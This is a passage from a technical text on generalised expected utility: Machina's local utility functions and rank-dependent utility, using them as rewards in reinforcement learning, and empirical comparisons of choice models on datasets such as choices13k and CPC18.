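U(x; F) = x − 0.01(x − μ)².

A fair coin flip between 0 and 100 has a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, so this person values it at 25. The local utility function at this lottery is x − 0.01(x − 50)², which gives −25 for an outcome of 0 and 75 for an outcome of 100. Raising the chance of 100 from 50% to 51% shifts 0.01 of probability between outcomes whose local utilities differ by 100, so the approximation gives an increase of 1.00, compared with the exact increase of 1.01. If the chance of 100 rises to 90%, the approximation gives 65, but the true value is 81.

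The approximation is too low because it values every extra percentage point at 1.00. This person values a chance p of winning 100 at exactly 100p², so each extra point is worth more than the one before. Recalculating the local utility before each of four ten-point steps adds 10, 12, 14 and 16, which raises the estimate to 77. With ever smaller steps, the estimate approaches 81.

Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, lists the local utilities of many models, including these.

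| Model | Local utility at F, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | u(x), the same for every F |
| Mean minus k times variance | x − k(x − μ)² |
| Quadratic utility | 2 Σ fⱼh(x, xⱼ) |
| Weighted utility | g(x)(u(x) − V(F)) / Σ fⱼg(xⱼ) |

Some models are not smooth everywhere. Cautious expected utility values a lottery at the lowest of several certainty equivalents, so V has a kink wherever a different one becomes the lowest. No single local utility function describes the person's preferences at a kink.

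### From local utilities to the whole preference

Adding up ever smaller steps works for any smooth V. Let Fₐ be the mixture that gives G with probability a and F with probability 1 − a. Then

V(G) − V(F) = ∫₀¹ Σ (gᵢ − fᵢ) U(xᵢ; Fₐ) da.

Someone who knew the local utility function at every lottery could therefore reconstruct the entire preference. Machina used this formula to extend three results from expected utility theory.

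- A person always respects stochastic dominance exactly when every local utility function never falls as x rises.
- A person dislikes every mean-preserving spread, a change that makes a lottery riskier but leaves its average alone, exactly when every local utility function is concave.
- One person is at least as risk-averse as another in every choice exactly when their local utility function is at least as concave at every lottery.

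The dominance result holds because, if G dominates F, moving from F to G shifts probability from worse outcomes to better ones. When every U rises with x, each step of that move raises V, so V(G) is at least V(F). Conversely, if some U falls between two outcomes, moving a small enough amount of probability from the lower outcome to the higher one lowers V.

The word "every" is important for a reward model because checking local utility at only one lottery can miss a preference for a smaller prize. At the coin flip, the mean–variance person's local utility rises from 0 to 100. But the function peaks at 50 above the lottery's mean. For a 10% chance of 100, the mean is 10, so local utility falls beyond 60. This person values a 10% chance of 100 at 1 and a 10% chance of 60 at 2.76, and so prefers the smaller prize.

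Some of a person's preferences between two lotteries stay the same when both lotteries are mixed with any third lottery in any proportion. These are the preferences that obey independence. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a preference for p over q is of this kind exactly when every local utility function gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. The local utilities together therefore identify the part of the person's preferences that follows expected utility.

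With outcomes between 0 and 100, the mean–variance person prefers both a sure 40 and a sure 30 to the coin flip. The preference for 40 survives any mixing, but the preference for 30 reverses if both options are mixed with a 90% chance of 100. The mixture containing the sure 30 is then worth 88.59, and the one containing the coin flip is worth 90.25. A cautious system could act only on preferences that survive any mixing, since these do not depend on what other risks the person faces. It would often have no guidance, though, because many pairs of lotteries have no such preference.

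### Does risk aversion grow as lotteries improve?

Smoothness alone predicts little about behaviour, so Machina added a hypothesis about how local utilities change. He defined risk aversion at x as the Arrow–Pratt ratio, −U″(x; F)/U′(x; F), which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls. He assumed that if one lottery dominates another, the ratio at the better lottery is at least as high for every x. The indifference curves in the triangle then fan out, as they must to fit the Allais choices.

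Machina proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to a general form of the common-consequence effect, and that it implies the common-ratio effect.

The hypothesis also accounts for a problem in measuring utility. An analyst can ask what sure amount is as good as an even chance of nothing or a large prize. Further questions then use that amount as an end point to fill in the utility curve. Under expected utility, using 25% or 75% chances instead should give the same curve, but under fanning out, higher probabilities give higher curves. In a 1974 experiment by Karmarkar, the curves of three people out of four rose with the probability used. McCord and de Neufville later found that most people's curves were lower with 25% chances than with even chances, but that 75% chances raised the curve for as many subjects as they lowered it. An analyst who always uses even chances would not notice that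 the answers depend on the probability.

Fanning out also has implications for safety decisions. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that, under expected utility, the cut in an accident's probability needed to offset a slightly larger loss is proportional to that probability. If someone facing a 1% risk needs a cut of 0.1 percentage points, they need 0.2 points at a 2% risk. Under Machina's hypothesis, the cut grows at most in proportion to the risk, so they would need no more than 0.2 points.

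The classic experiments support fanning out, and Battalio, Kagel and MacDonald reported Allais-type choices even in rats choosing between food rewards. But because the hypothesis is equivalent to the common-consequence effect, every reliable reversal of that effect counts against it, including those that Blavatskyy and colleagues counted and those that McGranaghan and colleagues found. Experimenters who used gambles from many parts of the triangle have found both fanning out and fanning in. The hypothesis therefore seems to describe choices in the questions that inspired it better than people's choices in general.

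An engineer can use local utilities without assuming that they fan out. The mean–variance person's local utilities, for instance, fan in, because a higher mean lowers the Arrow–Pratt ratio. That person would choose an 80% chance of 100 over a sure 60, but would choose a 25% chance of 60 over a 20% chance of 100, which is the reverse of the Allais pattern.

### Rank-dependent utility and infinite slopes

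For rank-dependent utility, write F(x) for the chance of getting x or less. With money prizes from 0 upwards and u(0) = 0, the value of a lottery is

V(F) = ∫ w(1 − F(x)) u′(x) dx.

This is the earlier weighted sum of steps in utility, written as an integral. Now replace F with a small chance t of getting y for sure. The chance of getting more than x rises by tF(x) if x is below y, and falls by t(1 − F(x)) if x is above y. Differentiating V at t = 0 gives

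U(y; F) = ∫₀ʸ w′(1 − F(x)) u′(x) dx − C,

where C does not depend on y. The slope of the local utility function is therefore

U′(x; F) = w′(1 − F(x)) u′(x).

So the person acts as if the value of extra money at x were multiplied by the slope of the weighting function, evaluated at the probability of getting more than x. The table shows how much each extra unit of money adds to local utility for someone whose utility equals money and who has Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting function.

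| Chances of 30, 24 and 18 | Between 18 and 24 | Between 24 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 15%, 80% | 0.63 | 1.35 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 2.05 | 0.84 |

A standard learner would infer that the person likes risk if it saw only small changes around the worst of these lotteries, and that the person is strongly risk-averse if it saw only small changes around the best. Yet the utility of money is the same straight line throughout. The person becomes more risk-averse as these three lotteries improve, a pattern called fanning out, but the weighting function does not guarantee it. If the chance of 18 stays at 5%, raising the chance of 30 from 60% to 90% increases the upper multiplier from 0.56 to 1.33, so the person becomes less risk-averse as the lottery improves.

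Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the local utility on the assumption that w has a continuous, finite slope. The 1992 function meets this condition only between the end points. It weights a 1% chance at 5.5 times its size, a 0.1% chance at 14 times and a 0.01% chance at 36 times. This ratio grows without limit as the chance approaches zero, so the slope there is infinite. The slope is also infinite at certainty, where lowering the probability by 0.1 percentage points lowers the weight by 23 times as much. Prelec's function also has an infinite slope at both end points when its parameter a is below 1.

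Where w has infinite slope, no finite local utility can describe the change. At a sure 3,000, for example, the first tiny chance of anything better or worse has an unlimited effect per unit of probability. The method fails at certainty, which is where the Allais choices begin. It also fails when a new outcome is better or worse than everything already possible, such as a disaster the current lottery rules out. If every outcome on a fixed list already has a positive probability, all the slopes are finite. An engineer could also cap the slope of w, but the model would understate how strongly people react to very small risks.

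Even with finite slopes, a rank-dependent person's local utility doesn't correctly predict the effect of changing the prizes themselves. Suppose the 24 in the lottery in the middle row of the table rises by 1. Under a smoother model, the gain would be the 30% chance multiplied by the slope of local utility at 24. But the slope drops there from 0.65 to 0.50, so this calculation gives either 0.20 or 0.15, while the true gain is 0.164, the prize's rank-dependent weight. Machina shows that such kinks are unavoidable in rank-dependent utility. In 1987, Chew, Karni and Safra showed that the results about dominance and risk aversion still hold for it, since they concern shifts of probability.

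### Fitting a separate utility around each base lottery

The standard learner already fits a local utility function if all the questions involve lotteries close to one another and the system trained on the answers produces outcomes with probabilities close to those in the questions. Sure outcomes are not close to one another, because each is a different corner of the simplex. The mean–variance person values every sure amount x at exactly x, so a learner that treated these values as utilities would expect the person to be risk-neutral. At the coin flip, however, their local utility is 2x − 0.01x² plus a constant, and they are clearly risk-averse.

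Researchers could deliberately learn local utilities by fitting a separate one around each of several lotteries, differentiating a single fitted V, or updating a local utility as a policy improves. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these methods on human choices, so the case for them rests on mathematics and simulations.

The simplest way for a reward model to use local utility functions is to start with several base lotteries that cover the situations the system will face, such as a safe treatment plan, a risky one and one in between. The experimenter asks people to choose between slightly altered versions of each base. The engineer then fits the standard learner separately to the answers for each base, which gives one utility function per base. To rank two new lotteries, the program uses the utility function from the nearest base or averages those from several nearby bases.

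Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Local Expected Utility on Hilbert Spaces*, works out when choices identify such a utility function, even when the options are whole paths of income or losses over time. The analyst must know the rule that turns differences in value into choice probabilities, and the differences between the options must vary in every direction that matters. For lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, the questions must together cover every way of shifting probability between outcomes. Even then, choices reveal only the product of an outcome's decision weight and its utility, unless the analyst measures the utilities separately. In 4,000 simulated estimations, the error fell as the data grew, and the confidence intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. But the simulated choosers had linear preferences, so the simulations tested how well the method recovers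 a single local utility function, not how well it tracks one that changes.

The main drawback is noise. Suppose the mean–variance person answers by the logit rule with β = 0.1. They choose between the coin flip and a lottery that gives a sure 40 with some probability and the coin flip otherwise.

| Share of cases replaced | True gain in value | Approximate gain | Chance of choosing the replacement | Answers needed to tell this from 50% |
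|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 50.4% | about 80,000 |
| 10% | 1.41 | 1.40 | 53.5% | about 800 |
| 100% | 15 | 14 | 82% | about 10 |

(The last column requires a gap of two standard errors.) Making the change ten times smaller multiplies the number of answers needed by about a hundred. It also makes the linear approximation more accurate, but here the approximation was already good for large changes, so asking about small changes would waste most of the effort. If V were more sharply curved, the experimenter would have to use smaller changes and accept more noise. Nobody knows the curvature in advance, so a pilot study would have to try several sizes of change.

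People may also simplify questions about nearly equal lotteries. In the dispute over rank dependence, Abdellaoui and colleagues argued that participants ignored what the two options had in common. If people cancel the shared 90% in the middle row, they are comparing a sure 40 with the coin flip, and the base lottery doesn't affect their answer. The learner would then estimate the same utilities at every base, which would wrongly suggest that people follow expected utility.

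Local utilities that are fitted separately can also contradict one another. They can be derivatives of a single V only if, once their constants and scales are matched, slightly raising the probability of x changes the utility of y by as much as the same increase in the probability of y changes the utility of x. Separate regressions don't enforce this. If the condition fails, the estimated gain from moving between two lotteries depends on the route, and leaving a lottery and returning to it can appear to make the person better off.

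### Fitting one smooth function and differentiating it

An engineer can avoid such contradictions by fitting V itself. A neural network takes a lottery's probabilities p and returns a number V(p), and the logit rule uses V(p) − V(q) in place of the difference in expected utility. Once the network is trained on people's choices, the software that computed its training gradients can also compute the derivative of V with respect to each probability at a given lottery. Subtracting the average of these derivatives at that lottery fixes the arbitrary constant and gives the local utility function.

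The questions no longer have to compare nearly equal lotteries. Choices between very different lotteries are less noisy and still constrain V, and the network interpolates V between them. Without noise, choices would determine V only up to an increasing transformation. Any smooth increasing transformation multiplies all the local utilities at a given lottery by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the person's attitude to risk there.

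V can predict choices well and still have inaccurate derivatives, because small ripples in V can change its slope a lot while hardly affecting its predictions for choices between distant lotteries. Networks built from the common ReLU unit are made of straight pieces, so their local utilities stay constant over a region and then jump. Smooth units avoid the jumps. The loss is also no longer convex in the network's parameters, so training may stop at a poor fit.

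When the order of the outcomes is known, the engineer can use Machina's theorem about dominance to constrain the network. The engineer gives the network the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome, instead of each outcome's probability, and builds it so that its output never falls when any of these chances rises. The network then respects dominance at every lottery, including those no one has been asked about. Forcing the local utilities to be concave would be less wise, because the model could not then learn that someone likes risk.

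Quadratic utility is a compromise between flexibility and reliable fitting. Its loss remains convex, and its local utilities change linearly with the probabilities and can be computed directly from the formula in the earlier table. It can describe risk aversion that rises or falls as lotteries improve, but not the very steep reactions near certainty.

### Using the local utility as a reward

A system that is learning to act may need to know only which small changes to its behaviour would be improvements. Its current policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, produces a lottery over outcomes. The engineer can use the local utility at that lottery as the reward, in a loop:

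1. Run the current policy many times and estimate the probability of each outcome. This gives F.
2. Set the reward for each outcome x to U(x; F).
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to improve the policy a little.
4. Estimate the new outcome probabilities, recalculate the reward and repeat.

Researchers already use this loop in reinforcement learning with general utilities, where the objective is a function of the occupancy measure (how often the policy visits each state or takes each action). *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) gives an algorithm that updates its estimate of the occupancy measure after every action, uses the objective's derivative at that estimate as the reward, and adjusts the policy. The algorithm can be applied to a person's preferences over lotteries only if the states record the final outcome of each run. Otherwise the occupancy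 measure would not distinguish events in the same run from events in different runs, so it could not show how risky the final result is.

Some standard reinforcement learning tools don't work when the reward changes with the policy. Bellman's equation, for example, normally gives the value of a state from its immediate reward and the value of the states that follow. With a general utility, the reward for reaching an outcome depends on how often the policy reaches it, so no fixed set of state values exists. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) shows that gradient methods can still find the best policy if the objective is concave in the occupancy measure. If the objective is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the gap between the current and best objective values shrinks exponentially.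 Without concavity, *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) guarantees only that the method approaches a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement.

Concavity in the probabilities means that a mixture is always worth at least the average of its parts. Many plausible preferences do not satisfy this. Suppose the mean–variance person's system can deliver a sure 30 or a 60% chance of 100. The person values these at 30 and 36, so they prefer the gamble. But the local utility at the sure 30, where the mean is 30, is 1.6x − 0.01x², apart from a constant. This gives the sure 30 a reward of 39 and the gamble an expected reward of 36, so a system that starts with the sure 30 keeps it. Adding a small chance of the gamble makes the person worse off, and they gain only if the system uses the gamble more than a third of the time. The engineer could detect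 this problem by starting the loop from several different policies and comparing their final values under V, which requires a model of V as well as its derivative.

Even with a concave V, the steps must be small. The person described earlier, who multiplies expected utility by the total chance of winning, prefers a coin flip between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000 to either one alone. At the sure 3,000, the gamble has the higher expected local utility, and at the gamble, the sure 3,000 does. A system that switched completely to the better option each time would alternate between them forever. In the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard optimisation technique, the system moves only part of the way, by a smaller fraction each round. For a smooth concave V, the gap between its V and the maximum then shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of rounds, and here the system converges to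 the even mixture.

Rank-dependent utility with the usual weighting function is neither concave nor convex in the probabilities, so the stronger guarantee does not apply to it. Also, as the policy becomes more reliable and the chance of a bad outcome approaches zero, the slope of w grows without limit, and so does the penalty for that outcome. The system would have to estimate the probability of a very rare event accurately to set the penalty. If the event never occurs in the sample, the estimated probability is zero and the penalty is infinite.

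In each round, an engineer without a model of V could ask people about small changes to the current policy's outcomes and fit the reward to their answers. This would keep the questions relevant to the system's next decision. But people would have to answer new questions whenever the policy moved far enough to change the local utilities, and these questions would compare nearly equal lotteries, which produce the noisiest answers.

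## Which models best predict the choices people make?

Every alternative to expected utility explains some choices that expected utility cannot, but usually needs extra parameters. To test whether these parameters improve predictions, researchers have fitted rival models to the same answers and compared how well they predict choices. Early tests used about a hundred questions, and recent ones use thousands. With enough data, prospect theory predicts better than expected utility, though by less than the Allais choices would suggest. Models in which a lottery's value depends on the other lottery on offer predict better than both.

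### The contests of 1994

Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people the same 100 questions about pairs of lotteries on two occasions. They then fitted expected utility and several generalisations of it to the answers. A generalisation always fits at least as well as expected utility, because it reduces to expected utility at some values of its extra parameters. They therefore tested whether the improvement in fit was large enough to justify those parameters. In a likelihood ratio test at the 5% level, one extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood of the answers by at least 1.92. They also used the Akaike information criterion, which subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter.

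Orme and Hey had 200 answers from each of 80 people and fitted 11 models to each person's answers separately. For roughly two people in five, no generalisation of expected utility fitted significantly better than expected utility itself. For the rest, at least one did, but not always the same one. Orme and Hey concluded that "expected utility plus noise" was a reasonable approximation and suggested that economists should think harder about the noise. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, point out that few experiments collect enough answers to fit models to each person separately. Even 200 noisy answers may be too few to reveal a small distortion of probabilities, so some of the people who seemed to follow expected utility may not have.

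Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, pooled several thousand choices from 23 datasets to find the theories that best balance simplicity and fit. They found four: mixed fanning (in which indifference lines fan out among poor lotteries and fan in among good ones), prospect theory, expected utility and expected value. Which of the four is best depends on how much the user values simplicity.

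Their most useful result for reward learning is that expected utility fitted well when both lotteries in a pair had the same possible outcomes, and poorly when they did not. For example, a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000 have different possible outcomes, while two lotteries that each give some chance of 0, 3,000 and 4,000 have the same ones. The usual probability weighting function also predicts the largest departures from expected utility when a choice makes an outcome impossible or certain, because the function is steepest near 0 and 1. An engineer could therefore rely on expected utility more safely when every plan carries some chance of every outcome than when only some plans rule out a disaster.

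The two teams also modelled error differently, as Hey (1999) explains in *Comparing Theories*. Camerer and Harless assumed that every answer had the same chance of being a mistake. Orme and Hey added a normally distributed error to the difference in value, so that people make mistakes often when the options are nearly equal and rarely when one is much better. With a constant error rate, all utility functions that favour the same options predict the same answers. How often people choose an option then doesn't show how much better it is, and a reward learner would lose most of the information it gets from the logit rule.

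### How many people follow expected utility?

In *Risk and Rationality* (2010), Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper sorted people into types, using two Swiss experiments and one Chinese one. Participants had given the sure amounts that they found as good as various lotteries. With two types, the likelihood of one person's answers is

L = πL₁ + (1 − π)L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the likelihoods under each type's parameters and π is the share of people who belong to type 1. A program estimates the share and the parameters together. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular person belongs to each type. If 20% of people are of type 1, for example, and someone's answers are 100 times as likely under type 1 as under type 2, that person belongs to type 1 with a probability of 96%.

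About 80% of the participants distorted probabilities in the way that prospect theory describes. The other 20% treated probabilities almost linearly and came close to maximising expected value. The shares were similar in all three experiments, and nearly everyone fell clearly into one of the two groups.

This 20% is about half the share that Orme and Hey found, but the two studies classified people differently. Orme and Hey counted a person as following expected utility unless the answers gave clear evidence against it. Bruhin and his co-authors assigned each person to whichever type fitted better. The first method overstates the share when data are scarce, and the second method's result depends on which types the model includes.

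Harrison and Rutström also estimated a mixture of expected utility and prospect theory and found support for both, but they estimated the fraction of choices, rather than people, that each theory described. Under their model, the same person may follow expected utility in one question and prospect theory in the next. A learner can use a few early questions to identify a person's type if that type is stable, but if the theory changes with the question, the learner has to infer what triggers the change.

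### Nearly ten thousand problems

For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on more than 30 times as many problems as the largest earlier dataset. They analysed 9,831 problems, and the public version of the dataset, choices13k, has about 13,000.

*A very quick primer on risky choice and prospect theory* reproduces one of these choice problems. Gamble A gives a 95% chance of winning 26 and a 5% chance of losing 1. Gamble B gives a 95% chance of winning 21 and a 5% chance of winning 23. A pays 24.65 on average and B pays 21.10, but people chose B 63% of the time. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameter estimates, cumulative prospect theory gives a value of 13.7 for A and 14.7 for B, so it predicts B. Expected utility theory, with the same utilities but undistorted probabilities,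 gives 16.6 for A and 14.6 for B, so it predicts A.

This is only weak evidence for CPT because just 15 people answered. Their individual rates of choosing B had a standard deviation of 0.38, so the 63% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the true majority could easily favour A. The dataset is valuable because it covers many problems, even though it measures each one imprecisely.

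Peterson and colleagues arranged theories in a hierarchy, from the most constrained to the least, and fitted a neural network for each level. In "neural EU", a network learns the utility u(x) of each payoff, and the rest of the model is the standard learner. "Neural PT" adds a learned weighting function, which it applies to each probability separately. The researchers trained the models on about 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others, so flexibility improved a model's score only if it helped with new problems. The table gives the share of problems in which each model predicted the gamble most people chose.

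| Model | What it can learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural EU | One utility function | 81.41% |
| Neural PT | One utility function and one weighting function | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each, blended according to the problem | 84.15% |
| Context-dependent network | Any smooth function of both gambles | 84.81% |

Replacing expected utility with prospect theory changes the predicted majority choice, on balance, in about nine problems in a thousand. One reason is that the learned weighting function raised low and medium probabilities much less than usual. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems. Kahneman and Tversky chose questions in which probability weighting makes a difference, and in most problems it doesn't.

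Unexpectedly, which of the two versions of prospect theory predicted better depended on the amount of data. CPT predicted better than neural PT with as much data as earlier experiments provided, but neural PT was slightly better with the full dataset. CPT's ranked weights stop it from predicting violations of stochastic dominance. This restriction prevents it from learning spurious patterns when data are scarce, but if people do sometimes choose dominated options, it makes CPT less accurate when data are plentiful. The result agrees with Bernheim and Sprenger's evidence against rank dependence, but it is weak support because the difference was small and people may choose a dominated option through carelessness.

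A network that takes all the payoffs and probabilities of a single gamble and returns one number is more general than prospect theory. It represents the general preference functional V, which assumes nothing about how payoffs and probabilities combine. It improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. Peterson and colleagues used it to predict choices but did not derive local utilities from it, so the accuracy of its slopes is untested. Still, its success suggests that engineers can fit such a network to people's choices if they have thousands of choice problems.

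### When the alternative changes a lottery's value

The largest gain came from giving the network both gambles at once. In such a model, how much a person values one gamble depends on the other, as in regret theory. To find out which information mattered, Peterson and colleagues returned to multiplying utilities by probability weights, and let each factor depend on different parts of the problem. Predictions improved only a little when utilities depended on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but a lot when they depended on the payoffs in both gambles. Also letting the weights depend on both gambles' probabilities added little more.

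The mixture-of-theories model puts this into a form people can read. It has two utility functions and two weighting functions, which a network blends in proportions that depend on both gambles. One learned utility function treats gains and losses symmetrically, and the other shows loss aversion. One weighting function is a straight line, and the other overweights small probabilities. So the model ranges from something close to expected utility to something close to classic prospect theory. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the variability of the payoffs best predicted which utility function it used. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model predicts a fixed probability that people will choose the worse gamble, regardless of the utilities.

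Peterson and colleagues tested 21 other well-known models, including several earlier theories in which the options affect each other, and none beat prospect theory. Their main findings held up in a further 1,000 problems with new participants. When they fitted the mixture model to individual people, its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard formula for prospect theory.

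In the mixture model, the value of gamble A depends on the gamble it is compared with, so the model can predict that a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The model could predict which of two treatment plans a patient would pick, but it doesn't give a system a single quantity to maximise over a thousand plans. An engineer who needs such a quantity has to give up some accuracy and use a model that assigns each lottery a value independent of the alternatives.

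### Prediction competitions and BEAST

Researchers who compare models on their own data can unintentionally favour one. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report an open competition, CPC18, in which teams had to submit their models before the organisers released the test results. Teams could train their models on 210 problems and had to predict average choices in 60 new ones. The problems included classic puzzles such as the Allais choices, problems with unknown probabilities, and many in which people chose repeatedly and saw the results.

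The organisers supplied a model called BEAST (best estimate and sampling tools) as a baseline. It assumes that people estimate each option's expected value and then adjust it after imagining a few possible results, without using a weighting function. In the model, people sometimes imagine results according to the stated probabilities, but at other times they treat all outcomes as equally likely, notice only whether they win or lose, or think about the worst case.

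These habits can produce the common-ratio effect. An 80% chance of 4,000 has an expected value 200 above that of a sure 3,000. But the sure amount is favoured by all three habits, because the gamble could pay nothing, wins less often, and would pay only 2,000 on average if its outcomes were equally likely. Dividing both chances of winning by four makes the worst outcome the same for both options. If all outcomes were equally likely, the chance of 4,000 would now pay more on average, at 2,000 against 1,500, so more people should choose it.

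The competition had twenty entries. The winner used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. Its inputs included features based on psychological theory and the predictions of BEAST. Plonsky and colleagues score each model by its equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people whose choices an experimenter would have to average to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. The winner scored 23.7. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second with 22.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th.

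Afterwards, the organisers compared BEAST with older models on the problems closest to classic experiments, where people knew the probabilities and had not yet seen any results. They fitted the older models to 182 of these problems and tested every model on another 48. They also used each model's predictions as one input to a random forest, another machine-learning method based on decision trees.

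| Model | Mean squared error alone | Mean squared error as an input to a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| CPT with random error | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| CPT without random error | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 0.0311 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

(In decision by sampling, people judge an amount by comparing it with others they remember. In the priority heuristic, they check the worst outcomes first and stop as soon as one option is clearly better.)

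BEAST had half the prediction error of CPT, but adding random error to CPT made a much larger difference, cutting its prediction error by a factor of seven. A model without random error predicts that everybody will choose the same option, which is rarely true. Orme and Hey's advice to think about the noise therefore still holds. The comparison also favored BEAST in some ways, because its parameters came from a larger training set and it was designed around an earlier competition whose 150 problems form part of this one.

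Plonsky and colleagues observe that feedback strongly affects choices even when people already know the odds and have nothing to learn from it. This may be another reason why Peterson and colleagues found so little overweighting of small probabilities, since people given problems like the one above saw the results of their choices. Someone who has repeatedly missed out on a 5% prize may stop giving that 5% chance extra weight. A learner trained on such data could make wrong predictions about a patient who will make the choice only once.

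On the larger dataset, BEAST beat every other model that Peterson and colleagues tried when they used small amounts of data, but it fell behind their best network when they used all of it. The competition's winning model, which combines BEAST with machine learning, has done better. In a version of the competition paper published in 2025, Plonsky and his co-authors call this model BEAST-GB and report that it predicts choices13k more accurately than neural networks trained on the choices alone.

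### Formulas found by computer, and language models

A neural network can predict choices well but reveal little about why people make them. Symbolic regression instead searches for a short formula. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) tested their version on choices13k. Their program builds formulas from payoffs, probabilities and simple operations, keeps those that best balance accuracy and length, and uses a language model to suggest improvements. It found these formulas, among others.

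| Formula | Mean squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every problem | 0.0488 | 50.4% |
| Expected value | 0.0256 | 77.2% |
| Payoffs raised to a power, as in expected utility | 0.0221 | 81.3% |
| Payoffs and probabilities both raised to a power | 0.0208 | 82.0% |
| Payoffs raised to a power, with Prelec's weighting function | 0.0200 | 82.4% |
| Different sensitivity to advantages of A and of B | 0.0190 | 81.1% |

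With ten constants or fewer, these formulas do about as well as Peterson and colleagues' neural versions of expected utility and prospect theory. The ranking depends on the measure used. The formula in the last row is the best at predicting how many people choose each gamble, but worse than several others at predicting which gamble the majority chooses. A reward learner relies on the choice frequencies, so mean squared error is the more relevant measure here.

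Hong and colleagues say that their program rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory, but this is generous, because the language model's training data surely covered both theories and the researchers' instructions described it as an expert in behavioural decision models. The formulas also have separate constants for gambles A and B, so the same prize can have a different utility in each. No version of expected utility allows that, and an engineer who wanted utilities for a reward model would have to force the two sets of constants to be equal.

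Their main experiment tested how people choose when they have to combine risks themselves. Participants decided which of two customers to target with a promotion, knowing each customer's chance of buying before and after it. Half of them also saw the resulting lottery, meaning the chances of zero, one and two sales. Expected utility, prospect theory and CPT predicted this half's choices almost equally well, with errors of 0.0316, 0.0316 and 0.0315. The other half seem not to have worked out the lottery. A formula based mainly on the customers' chances of buying after the promotion predicted their choices with an error of 0.0364, against 0.0401 for prospect theory. So if a patient hears about several separate risks of a treatment, a model of choice between lotteries may describe the patient's answers poorly, whichever theory it uses.

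Researchers have since given more of this work to AI systems. *OptScientist* (2026) describes a program that builds candidate variables from decision theory and searches for formulas that fit the CPC18 data. One variable it selected compares payoffs with what the other option would have paid, which again suggests that regret influences choices. The study split about 510,000 individual choices at random into training and test sets, so answers to the same problem can fall into both. This makes the test easier than the competition's, in which every test problem was new.

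*Centaur* (2024) uses no formula. It is a general language model trained further on written descriptions of 160 psychological experiments, covering 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. Its developers wanted one model of all human cognition, on the grounds that prospect theory doesn't cover how people learn, plan or explore. Such a model may predict choices well in many settings, but it gives no utilities or probability weights. An engineer who wanted to know what people value would have to infer it from the model's simulated choices, which has the same problems as inferring it from real ones.

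### Careless answers in choices13k

Peterson and colleagues collected their choices online, and online participants may pay less attention than people in a laboratory. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Tobias Thomas and co-authors trained models on different datasets and tested each on the others. They found that the models had learned the behavior of one set of participants as well as how people choose in general. When one gamble stochastically dominated the other, choices in choices13k were consistently closer to 50–50 than those in laboratory data.

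They suspected extra noise, so they added a model of structured decision noise to a network trained on laboratory choices. The combined model predicted choices13k better than every other model that had not been trained on that dataset.

This kind of noise can be mistaken for evidence of a new theory. If 20% of answers are random clicks, at least 10% of answers will favour the worse gamble, however bad it is. The logit rule cannot reproduce this floor, because it predicts that the share will fall towards zero as the difference in value grows. A more flexible model can, so it will score better.

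Dominated gambles were also one of the two kinds of problem in which Peterson and colleagues' best network differed most from the simpler theories. Part of the apparent effect of context may therefore come from inattention. Inattention probably does not explain all of it, because the other kind of problem, in which people weigh a likely loss against high uncertainty, has no obviously wrong answer. A reward learner could include a rate of random answers as one more parameter, which is a simple addition and keeps carelessness from distorting the utilities.

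### Why randomly drawn lotteries cannot refute expected utility

Neural EU predicts choices13k less well than neural PT, but this doesn't show that people in the dataset violated expected utility. The problems use randomly drawn prizes, and Lim and Strzalecki prove that whatever answers people give to such questions, some utility function fits them.

The proof relies on the fact that when prizes come from a continuous range, each question has at least one prize that appears in no other question. The analyst can set that prize's utility high or low enough to explain the answer without affecting any other question.

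Real experimenters round their prizes, so the same prize can appear more than once. Lim and Strzalecki checked the 4,741 people in choices13k who had answered at least two questions. When a question was repeated, they took the person's more frequent answer as that person's preference. Nobody violated expected utility, because some utility function would have fit any answers each person could have given. The result changes when the utility function has to meet further conditions.

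| Condition on utility | People who could have violated it | People who did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| More money is better | 2,035 | 414 (20%) |
| More money is better, and each extra unit adds less | 4,335 | 1,791 (41%) |

Some of these violations are probably slips. When Lim and Strzalecki used only questions that a person had answered the same way all five times, the 20% fell to 9%, though this also left fewer questions in which a violation could appear. The bottom row partly reflects people's tendency to take risks when they face losses, which a concave utility function cannot describe.

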